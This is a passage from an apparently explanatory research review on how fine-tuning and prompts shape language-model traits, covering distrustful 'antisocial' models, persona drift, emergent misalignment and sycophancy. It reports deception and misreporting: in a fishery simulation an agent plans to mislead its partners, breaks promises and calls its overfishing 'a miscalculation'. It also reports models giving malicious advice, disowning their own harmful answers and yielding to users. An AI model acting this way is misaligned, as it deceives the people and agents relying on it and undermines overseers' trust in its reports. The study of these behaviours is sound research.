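Starting out wary of people is useful if the model can drop that wariness when a person turns out to be honest. To test this, Kumar and colleagues had models judge the user's intent in 300 tasks, each written as a benign, a malicious and an ambiguous request. The antisocial copies saw bad intent in 78% of the benign requests, while no other model did so in more than 2%. They also saw it in 99% of the ambiguous requests, compared with at most 23% for the other models.

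Some requests came with five earlier ones from the same fictional user, which were either helpful or exploitative. For example, a college instructor had asked for a lesson outline either to help students with different levels of preparation or to give one class an unfair edge over others. The prosocial, self-advancing and task-focused copies were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to see bad intent in an ambiguous request after the exploitative history than after the helpful one. The antisocial copies were equally likely to see it after either history.

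The antisocial copies were already at 99%, so an exploitative history couldn't have raised the figure much. A helpful history could have lowered it substantially but didn't. When the models classified the history alone, the original model labeled almost none of the helpful histories and 78% of the exploitative ones as showing bad intent. The antisocial copies gave that label to 85% to 95% of histories of either kind.

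The same pattern appeared when people asked for advice. One user, who had already done a lot for their husband, asked whether it was wrong not to help him negotiate a cheaper car repair. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated, while an antisocial copy described someone using the negotiation "as a tool for emotional leverage".

The amounts of money sent are weaker evidence of this resistance to updating. A generous record raised what the original model sent to a chatbot user from $0.42 to $5.99, but raised what the antisocial copies sent only from $3.01 to $3.66, which looks like a prior that favorable evidence can't shift. Kumar and colleagues then trained new copies on a version of the antisocial documents with most descriptions of how AI assistants behave removed. These copies sent a chatbot user $2.28 with no record and $7.25 after a generous one. They were just as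 convinced that users are exploitative, so the difference in how the two sets of copies responded to evidence must have come from other details of the documents.

Suspicion didn't make the antisocial copies more careful, which is a more serious problem for a help desk. Kumar and colleagues scored each model's choice of response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for direct help. On malicious requests, the original model averaged 0.03 and the antisocial copies averaged 0.27. The copies gave more help with these requests after an exploitative history than after a helpful one. A model trained this way would treat honest callers with suspicion and still be more likely than the original to help a thief.

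One possible reason is that the documents also changed the models' own character. On a personality test, the antisocial copies gave Machiavellian answers 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the original model. This is an example of narrow training having broad side effects. A model that expects exploitation and one that is willing to exploit others may look alike in a trust game, but the difference would matter a lot if the model were used on a help desk.

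### A shared fishery

Kumar and colleagues used a simulation called GovSim to see what happens when models have to cooperate for longer. Five agents (models acting on their own) share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss what to do next. The fish left in the lake double before the next month, up to 100 tons. If the lake holds *S* tons and the agents catch *H* in total, next month's stock is

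$$S_{\text{next}} = \min\big(100,\; 2(S - H)\big)$$

A group that starts with a full lake can take 50 tons a month forever, which is 10 tons per agent. An agent that takes more earns more that month but leaves less for everyone later. A group succeeded if more than five tons remained at the start of month 12.

| Group | Runs that reached month 12 | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
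| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

A single antisocial agent ruined every group. It took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while every other agent took 10. In all 15 runs, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. In 32 of the 39 cases where it made a promise about its next catch, it then asked for more than it had promised.

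In one run that collapsed, the antisocial agent, Luke, caught 25 tons in the first month and the others caught 10 each, leaving 35 tons, which doubled to 70. When the others objected, Luke apologised and proposed a limit of 15 tons each, which the group accepted. In a private note the next month, Luke called the agreement "a tool for manipulation, not a binding contract". Luke asked for 25 tons again, the lake ran out, and Luke told the group the catch had been "a miscalculation on my part".

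The original models were partly responsible for the collapse. Five catches of 15 tons come to 75, more than the 70 tons in the lake, so the agreement would have emptied it even if everyone had complied. The antisocial agent overfished and persuaded its partners to accept a bad rule, and they didn't check the arithmetic. A group of more capable models might have lasted longer.

The results for groups of identical copies are harder to interpret, because training on documents had damaged the models' ability to play. Some wrote article-like text instead of a number. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave every model, including the original, 100 steps of extra training in using software tools, which reduced the failures but didn't end them. In one all-antisocial group, the discussion of fishing quotas ended with two identical paragraphs about the hidden motives behind a request to summarise some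 findings. Even the prosocial groups did much worse than the original models, which suggests that part of the damage came from the training method rather than the beliefs.

That objection is weaker for the mixed groups, where the prosocial agent had the same training and did almost no harm. OLMo's mixed groups, which had no extra tool training, showed the same contrast less clearly. None of the 15 groups with an antisocial agent reached month 12, compared with 7 of the 15 with a prosocial one. Groups of five original OLMo models reached month 12 in only 3 of 5 runs, and groups of five prosocial copies never did.

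### How much text does it take?

Documents about exploitative users would be a small part of any real training data, so Kumar and colleagues mixed the antisocial documents with ordinary web text. When the antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text (about 130 documents, each repeated roughly three times), the models endorsed 64% of the antisocial claims, compared with 13% for models trained on web text alone.

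The amount of money models sent to a stranger didn't track the antisocial share as closely. They sent $4.38 on average when the share was 1% and $3.51 when it was 100%. With the rewritten documents, they sent $5.41 and $4.88. The 1% result is good evidence that a little text can change what a model says about people, but much weaker evidence that it can change how the model treats them.

Putting text into pre-training also differs from fine-tuning a finished model on it, because post-training comes afterwards and may undo the effect. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and added about 1% synthetic documents about how AI systems behave. Stories of AIs behaving well cut the share of harmful choices on a test from 45% to 9%, and much of that benefit survived post-training. Stories of AIs behaving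 badly raised the share to 51%, but after post-training those models made fewer harmful choices than models trained without the stories. Other training schedules did produce a lasting increase. Nobody has run the equivalent test for beliefs about users, so we don't know whether a distrustful prior would survive post-training.

### Other explanations

The antisocial documents describe chatbots helping people do bad things. Perhaps the models learned that AI assistants misbehave, and acted accordingly. The rewritten documents are one test of this. Copies trained on them still had very low trust in people and wrecked every fishery they joined. However, a few of the rewritten documents still described AI systems built for manipulation.

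Kumar and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen on some of the misaligned-AI documents that Tice and colleagues released. These copies endorsed only 8% of the claims about exploitative users. When one of them joined four original models in the fishery, 5 of 15 groups reached month 12. The copy often overfished, but in 102 private decisions it never planned to mislead the others, and it nearly always described its catch as cooperative. After seeing an exploitative record, it sent little to either a person ($0.71) or a device ($1.19), so it didn't single out people as the antisocial copies had.

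Another possible explanation is the gloomy tone of the documents. As a control, Kumar and colleagues trained a copy on sad stories in which nobody was at fault, such as one about a frost that destroyed an orchard's blossom. This copy didn't become suspicious of users, but it sent only $2.50 in a set of trust games, while the original sent $3.50 and the antisocial copies sent $4.10. A low transfer alone is therefore poor evidence of distrust, since training on sad stories that blame nobody can also produce it. The evidence from people and devices, and from the judgements of intent, is more convincing.

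The antisocial copies had also moved furthest from the usual assistant character, as measured by the Assistant Axis. If that movement caused their distrust, limiting it should have narrowed the gap between the prosocial and antisocial copies. With activation capping, which limits how far a model can move along the axis, the gap in what they sent instead grew slightly, from $1.77 to $2.26, and their beliefs hardly changed. Steering the models along directions for particular characters or emotions had little effect at realistic strengths. These tests cover only the directions that Kumar and colleagues measured, so a change of character could still be part of the explanation.

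### Training a model's view of itself

Trust might also depend on what a model has learned about itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models, including some from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, on brief reactions to everyday events. The training set for each belief had about 340 replies, written as if by someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Almost none of the replies named the belief.

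The models learned the belief behind the reactions. Wu and colleagues gave them 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, and checked which reply each model gave the highest probability. On kinds of questions not covered in training, such as why an event had happened, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The change also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the "capable" ones.

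The effects on trust were small. In a trust game, models trained to believe they were worthless sent 2 to 4 percentage points less of their money than models trained to believe they were worthy, a difference of 20 to 40 cents out of $10. Wu and colleagues had expected believing they were unlovable to affect models' trust most, but the effect ranged from almost nothing to about 4 points. Models with that belief expected worse treatment from other people, but the other negative beliefs lowered their expectations nearly as much. The experiments differ too much from Kumar and colleagues' for a precise comparison, but training a model on claims about other people seems to be a more direct way to change how much it trusts them.

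Wu and colleagues, unlike Kumar and colleagues, also tested whether putting the belief in a prompt had the same effect as training. They tried a single sentence, a short description of a persona, and the description with examples. At least one of these prompts reproduced the effect of training in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Sometimes a prompt had a larger effect: training Llama-3.1-8B to believe it was incapable, instead of capable, made it 13 points more likely to give up on hard problems, while a one-sentence prompt made a difference of 33.5 points. They didn't test prompts on the trust game. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't generally shift a model further than a prompt does at first, so any advantage would have to come from how well the shift lasts.

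Some of the trained shift did depend on the prompt. The training data included an instruction telling the models that they were an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When that instruction was removed or replaced with the standard one to be a helpful assistant, the shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. Part of a fine-tuned disposition can depend on the setting in which the model was trained, so developers should test the model in the setting where people will use it.

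### Rounds of a game and turns of a conversation

The trust-game results provide little evidence about how long a trained disposition lasts, because the model made each decision in a single call. The past exchanges it saw were a record of what other people had done. It hadn't played those rounds or written anything earlier in the conversation, so showing it ten exchanges instead of three gave it more evidence but didn't test the effect of a longer conversation.

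The fishery comes closer, because the same agent made repeated choices and took part in the discussions. The antisocial agent kept breaking its promises over several rounds, even after its partners objected. But most of those games ended within a few months, and the agent faced the same temptation to overfish every month. A model would get far fewer reminders of what it had learned about people in forty turns about recipes and travel, the kind of conversation in which prompted characters faded in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues didn't test long conversations either, or whether contrary evidence could weaken the beliefs they had trained.

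## Does a fine-tuned disposition last longer than a prompted one?

A fine-tuned disposition probably lasts longer than a prompted one, but the evidence is indirect. Fine-tuned characters have usually held up better than prompted ones. However, no published experiment appears to have given one model the same trait by prompting and, separately, by fine-tuning, then followed both versions through a long conversation with the prompt still in place.

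### Character training

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their chatbots to have a particular character, but they don't publish the full method. Maiya and colleagues built an open version and used it to give 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

They first wrote a constitution for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

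The next stage was preference training. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution in its system prompt and answered a set of user requests in character. The small model answered the same requests without the constitution. Training then adjusted the small model's weights to favour the larger model's answers over its own, so it no longer needed a prompt to play the character.

In the last step, the small model wrote its own training text. It produced 10,000 answers to ten prompts for reflection, such as one asking for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. In these texts, it filled in details missing from the constitution. For example, a Llama model with a nonchalant character wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Maiya and colleagues then trained the model on all 12,000 texts.

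To test whether the characters were more than role-play, they added instructions to drop the character to 500 user requests. One instruction was to ignore any notion of role-play and respond in a way "that feels true to your real identity". A classifier (a program trained to recognise the 11 characters) then tried to identify the character from each reply. Prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. The classifier still recognised steered characters well in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. On average, it recognised the fine-tuned characters best.

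This test is somewhat unfair to prompts. If the system prompt asks for sarcasm and the user then asks the model to be itself, the model can reasonably follow the later instruction by dropping the sarcasm. A fine-tuned model gets only the user's instruction, and if sarcasm has become its default, it can follow that instruction by being sarcastic. The result is still good evidence that fine-tuning changed the default.

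A second test came closer to a conversation. The original model, before any character training, wrote the first reply in its usual manner. The user then said "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model wrote the next reply. The classifier's scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Model | Preference training only | With the model's own texts added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
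| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The fully trained models usually kept their character after a reply in the wrong voice. But the dialogues had only two turns, all three models have fewer than 10 billion weights, and the test didn't include a prompted model. Maiya and colleagues also didn't test the last training step's two kinds of text separately, so we don't know why that step helped so much. The reflections may have deepened the character, or the ten-turn conversations may have given the model practice at staying in character partway through a dialogue.

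### Sixty turns in character

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, followed fine-tuned characters for much longer. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B in several ways to play book characters such as Sherlock Holmes. Each character had a full profile of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a summary of about 100. The full profiles were available to every training method, but the test prompts contained only the summary.

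The scores below measure how well the replies matched the character's profile, on a scale that goes up to 100:

| Training method | Turn 10 | Turn 60 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example dialogues. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, it holds conversations and receives rewards for staying consistent. In Xu and colleagues' own method, on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its side of a conversation with only a short description of the character in its prompt. A slowly updated copy of the model, which has the full profile, then calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible word at each point in the replies. Training moves the first model's probabilities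 towards the copy's. The practice conversations were 20 turns long at first and 40 later.

At turn 32, a user asked Holmes about his morning routine. The self-distilled model began, "Routine is the enemy of the observant mind," while the model with supervised fine-tuning said it usually woke up early and had breakfast.

Training a model on its own long conversations might help a disposition last. A model trained only on well-written examples learns to continue conversations in which all the character's earlier replies are good, but in a real conversation it wrote those replies itself. If one of them is bland, the model is in a situation its training never covered, and it may continue in the same bland style.

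Suppose a model has a 1% chance of slipping out of character on any turn. Over a 60-turn conversation, it will be out of character for less than one turn on average if it always recovers by the next turn, and for about 15 if it never recovers. A model trained on its own conversations encounters its own slips and learns what the character would say after them.

Xu and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. When they replaced the model's own conversations with other text, its average score on a role-playing test fell from 3.51 to 3.29 out of 5, more than when they removed any other part of the method. They didn't repeat that comparison at 60 turns. Multi-turn reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own conversations, yet the model's score fell more than twice as much as with self-distillation, so feedback on every word may matter too.

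The experiment's biggest gap is that its 60-turn test included no model that relied on a prompt alone. A detailed prompt might have competed well, since on the same character-playing test the untrained model with the full profile in its prompt scored 3.81, well above the self-distilled model with only the summary. Nobody knows whether it would still have been ahead at turn 60. Xu and colleagues also report only one result for each training method, without a margin of error. They found that every method deteriorated faster after 60 turns.

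Their results also show that fine-tuning can make a model more dependent on its prompt. Replacing the full profile with the summary lowered the score by 0.90 points for the untrained model, 1.23 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.57 after self-distillation. Supervised fine-tuning had mostly taught the model to make better use of a detailed description, with much less of the character stored in the weights. The fine-tuning method therefore affects how much of the disposition still depends on the prompt.

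### Simulated meetings

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, used larger models and did include prompt-only ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B on transcripts of public meetings so the models could speak as particular judges, school board members and councillors, then simulated whole meetings. Both the fine-tuned and the original models had system prompts describing the person they were playing, so the experiment compared a prompt alone with a prompt plus fine-tuning.

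A classifier tried to tell from each remark which person the model was playing. The table shows how its accuracy changed between the first and last tenth of the meetings, in percentage points:

| Model | Prompt only | Prompt and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −18 | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4 | −9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −10 | +10 |

Fine-tuning helped two of the three models. The pattern was much the same in another version that also labelled each remark with its purpose, such as proposing a motion. In that version, the prompt-only models changed by −14, +1 and −12 points and the fine-tuned ones by +3, −3 and +8. These estimates are rough because they average over only three institutions. The standard errors for the prompt-only GPT-OSS and Qwen figures in the table are 10 and 13 points.

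Merrill and Srivastava also measured how often a remark was plausible for the person, even if someone else could have said it. By that measure, the prompt-only models hardly drifted, so there was little drift for fine-tuning to prevent. The fine-tuned models became slightly more convincing as the meetings went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this is because the training examples came with earlier dialogue, which made the later parts of a simulation more like the training.

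In the simulations, the models received only the latest 1,024 tokens of the meeting, or perhaps 750 words, so the description of the person never had a long history after it, unlike a prompt at turn 40 of an ordinary conversation. If a long history weakens a prompt by diluting it, this experiment would have missed most of the effect.

### When the prompt is gone

In *EduPersona*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger advantage for fine-tuning. They rewrote real classroom dialogues to suit ten student personalities, such as highly anxious or not very conscientious, and used these dialogues to fine-tune three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the fine-tuned models with GPT-4o in a ten-turn English lesson. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.92 out of 1 for staying in character, and all three scored at least 0.8 in the last five turns. GPT-4o averaged 0.48.

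However, the instructions describing the student disappeared during the lesson. GPT-4o had nothing else to keep it in character, so its low score doesn't show that a prompt loses its effect while the model can still read it. The comparison also used different models instead of testing one model both ways. The result does show that a fine-tuned character can last after its prompt is gone. That would have helped with Paul, the assistant whose software stopped sending the persona whenever a session resumed.

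Some personalities were harder to maintain than others, even after fine-tuning. In a separate test of single replies across the three models, highly anxious students scored 0.90 for consistency, while highly conscientious ones scored 0.73. Fine-tuning made all ten personalities more consistent, but it helped the highly open and highly conscientious students least.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, used a system prompt to make Llama 3 8B deeply pessimistic and talked to it for up to 40 turns. The model could take in 8,192 tokens, and once the conversation exceeded that limit, the software dropped the oldest text first. The model stayed pessimistic until about turn 36, when the software dropped the system prompt and the share of pessimistic replies fell straight to zero.

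A sudden drop like this suggests a lost prompt, since drift is usually more gradual. Averaging over many conversations can hide the difference. If the prompt disappeared at different turns in different conversations, such as turn 30 in one and turn 60 in another, the average could decline smoothly even though every conversation had a sudden drop. Researchers therefore need to look at individual conversations as well as the average.

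Xu and Sheng also tried repeating the prompt at every turn. This kept the style but used 40% of the available context, which filled up by turn 23. Their own solution was to edit the weights directly. They recorded the model's activations with and without the style prompt and took the average difference as the direction of the style, *r*. They then changed the matrices *W* that determine what each layer adds to the activations:

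$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top} W$$

The weight edit multiplies the part of each layer's output that lies along *r* by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, so the edit more than doubled that part. The edited model kept its style in over 98% of replies throughout the test. This shows that a change to the weights can hold for 40 turns, though the edit isn't fine-tuning, because it needs no examples of the desired replies.

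The prompted style barely faded before the prompt disappeared, which seems to conflict with other studies, where prompted characters faded gradually. The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a gradual change. The prompt asked for "deep despair", but the LLM judge was told to fail a reply only if it clearly lacked the style. A model that went from despairing to slightly gloomy could have passed every time.

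Xu and Sheng came close to running the missing comparison. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with preference training on 10,000 examples for each style, but tested those versions only on single replies. Averaged over eight styles, the fine-tuned versions used the right style 82% of the time, compared with 99% for the system prompt. A company choosing between the two methods would need to know whether the fine-tuned version is stable enough in long conversations to make up for its lower starting point. Running the fine-tuned versions through the same 40-turn test, with enough context to keep the prompt in place, would help to answer that.

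### How far a narrow change spreads

A fine-tuned disposition may also be more likely to last if training changed the model's character rather than a few habits, because a new character should carry over when the conversation moves to a new subject and habits may not.

Character training seems to change more than the traits it targets. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, and an LLM judge guessed the choice from the reply. They used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits by how strongly a model preferred them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character. Training also made the models less likely to choose traits opposed to the new character, although the constitutions described only the desired behaviour.

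Narrow training can also produce a broad, unintended change. Researchers call one version of this emergent misalignment. They first saw it when GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code, began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the car-maintenance version for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

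Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pre-training text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed them.

Their explanation is that training on bad advice makes the model more likely to act like the nasty characters it learned in pre-training, because those characters would give such advice, and that it takes on their other behaviour as well. This fits Marks and colleagues' rule of thumb about how training on a reply shapes the Assistant.

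The model can change internally before its answers do. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the model still gave no malicious answers in the tests. Malicious answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer who checked only the answers could miss an early change in the model's character.

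### How easily further training reverses it

The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so a user's messages can temporarily change the model's behaviour but can't remove a fine-tuned disposition. More fine-tuning can remove it, sometimes quickly. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained it on secure code. After 35 retraining steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice instead, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

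Those figures overstate how complete the reversal was. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour remained slightly more common than in the original model. Retraining on health advice removed most of the general malice but less of the habit of writing insecure code, which remained more common than in the model retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

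Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that part of the apparent recovery in their experiments came from the length of the training answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it, so recovery seemed to have made the model resistant.

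The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again. They also write in their abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but their results with matched lengths still show the model realigning soon after training on safe advice began. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the model's resistance to being misaligned again than on its rapid realignment. It used only eight test questions, with 50 answers to each.

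Going by these results, a fine-tuned disposition might hold for hundreds of turns of conversation and still disappear the next time someone trains the model. If a company fine-tuned its help-desk model to be wary, and later trained it on a few hundred examples of friendlier service, the company would need to test again whether the model was still wary.

### When behaviour and self-description disagree

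In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that whether a model's account of itself changes along with its behaviour depends on the fine-tuning data. The two should always change together if fine-tuning simply replaces one character with another. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful examples, then asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one.

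The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned description. But when the researchers asked each question ten times and kept the worst answer, these last three versions gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

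The same three versions also tended to disown their harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code version one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. All three versions still rated themselves as a little more misaligned than the original model rated itself, with scores between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04, on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned).

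This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the training selects a single malicious character. Early analysis of activations suggests that the models represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately, so training could change one without changing the other much. Asking these three versions about their disposition would have been misleading, as with Kumar and colleagues' distrustful models.

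### Training that carries over to new situations

Fine-tuning meant to improve a model's behaviour can also generalise less widely than developers want. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

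These results suggest that examples of the right behaviour in one setting may not be enough to give a model a stable character. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The effects of narrow training could easily be mistaken for drift in a long conversation. Suppose a company fine-tunes its help-desk model to be wary, but only on examples about lost passwords. The model asks for proof of identity when a user wants a password reset at turn 1, but not when the same user wants a colleague's home address at turn 40. The model may have behaved differently because the request changed, rather than because the conversation was long. The company could test this by asking for the address at the start of a new conversation. If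 the model still gives it out without asking for proof, its wariness never covered addresses, and the company needs broader training examples more than a way to prevent drift.

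## Do a model's own defaults change during long conversations?

A model's behavior can change during a conversation even without an assigned persona. Copies of a model can cooperate less with each other as the record of past rounds grows, and in Reani and colleagues' 100-turn conversations, even replies given without instructions became less warm. A company that never told its help-desk model how wary to be still needs to know whether the model will treat a caller the same way at turn 40 as at turn 1.

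In the experiments so far, defaults change, often within the first few exchanges. A conversation's content usually seems to matter more than its length.

### Debate, persuasion and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. In the debate task, two models from different families argued opposite sides of a safety or moral question for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's mind using a set technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. In two further tasks, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a political topic online, and nobody tried to persuade it.

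A stated belief changed if the model switched between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the model a task in which its choice of action implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. The table shows the percentage of answers or actions that changed:

| Model | Beliefs, debate | Behaviour, debate | Beliefs, reading | Behaviour, reading | Beliefs, research |
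|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 |

Persuasion with facts changed even more of GPT-5's stated beliefs (72.7%) but only 27.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Reading and research usually moved models less than debate did, perhaps partly because those tasks used political survey questions and the debates used different ones.

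Geng and colleagues also varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the change in stated beliefs came early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A company that only asked the model for its views might therefore wrongly conclude that its behaviour had stopped changing too.

### How much of the change is reasonable?

The 54.7% figure may not apply to GPT-5's other beliefs, because the debates covered safety requests that one model had accepted and another had refused, and moral questions on which models often disagree. When two models disagree, at least one starts with a debatable answer, so changing it may be an improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety requests, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this helped it convince its partner that a request was harmful. If GPT-5 then stopped helping with that request, it may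 have shown good judgement. The percentages also include answers that would have changed by chance or after an unrelated conversation of the same length.

A user's opinion can sway a model much more on contested questions. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge whether someone in a short story had acted wrongly. The user then made one comment and asked for the verdict again. As a control, the researchers repeated the exchange without the comment. When the user expressed the opposite opinion, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where the model's own repeated verdicts had been split than on stories where they had all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 25.5 points across all stories and 91.7 points on the ten most contested. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, and its verdicts didn't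 shift even on contested stories.

The effect also depended on how the user disagreed. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict more often when the user stated the opposite view (38.1 points above the control) than when the user mildly questioned the verdict (4.7 points). Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with 13.1 points for the opposite view and 21.7 for mild questioning. The models' rankings under the two kinds of comment were almost unrelated, so a model that resists one may not resist the other.

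Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a change of answer is either right or wrong. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without writing out any working. Counting changed answers would not distinguish the two. Geng and colleagues didn't compare sound arguments with irrelevant ones, so their debate results have the same problem.

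Geng and colleagues did try something similar with the reading task, where models usually moved towards the politics of the text. For each survey question, they hid between 10 and 200 of the most relevant sentences. Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with those sentences hidden, compared with 90% after the full texts. These figures come from a small selection of texts and questions, on which Grok 4 changed far more of its answers than in the main experiment. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information in it.

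Their reverse test weakens that conclusion. When Grok 4 saw only the ten most relevant sentences, it still changed 77% of its answers, and with 50 sentences it changed the full 90%. The relevant sentences were therefore nearly enough on their own. Removing 200 sentences from a book that argues for a political position probably still leaves plenty of relevant material.

### A user who keeps disagreeing

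An unreasonable change is easier to recognise when the user is wrong. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was confidently mistaken and never conceded. This simulated user challenged the tested model for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. Half of the conversations began with a question that assumed a false claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and half with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. A conversation ended when the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, decided that the tested model had asserted the user's belief as its own.

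The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model had given way by a certain turn:

| Model | False fact, turn 5 | False fact, turn 10 | False fact, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

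The false-fact figures include a few conversations (2% to 8%) in which the model didn't give the correct answer in the first place.

These totals can only rise, so they don't show that a model gets weaker as the conversation goes on. A better measure is the share of the remaining conversations in which it gives way. Claude Sonnet 5 was still holding out in 58 of the false-fact conversations after turn 5, and it gave way in 20 of them over the next five turns. After turn 20 it was holding out in 28, and it gave way in only two of those. The risk fell over time, perhaps because the model had already given way in the conversations where its position was weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to weaken at first. It gave way in about half of its conversations between turns 2 and 5, then in 42 of the remaining 49 by turn 10.

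Cumulative totals also magnify the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly decided that 1% of firm replies had given way, it would end about 22% of 25-turn conversations early even if the model never wavered. That error rate would be enough to explain the stereotype results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but not the much higher totals for false facts. A human checker agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled replies, which isn't precise enough to rule out a 1% error rate.

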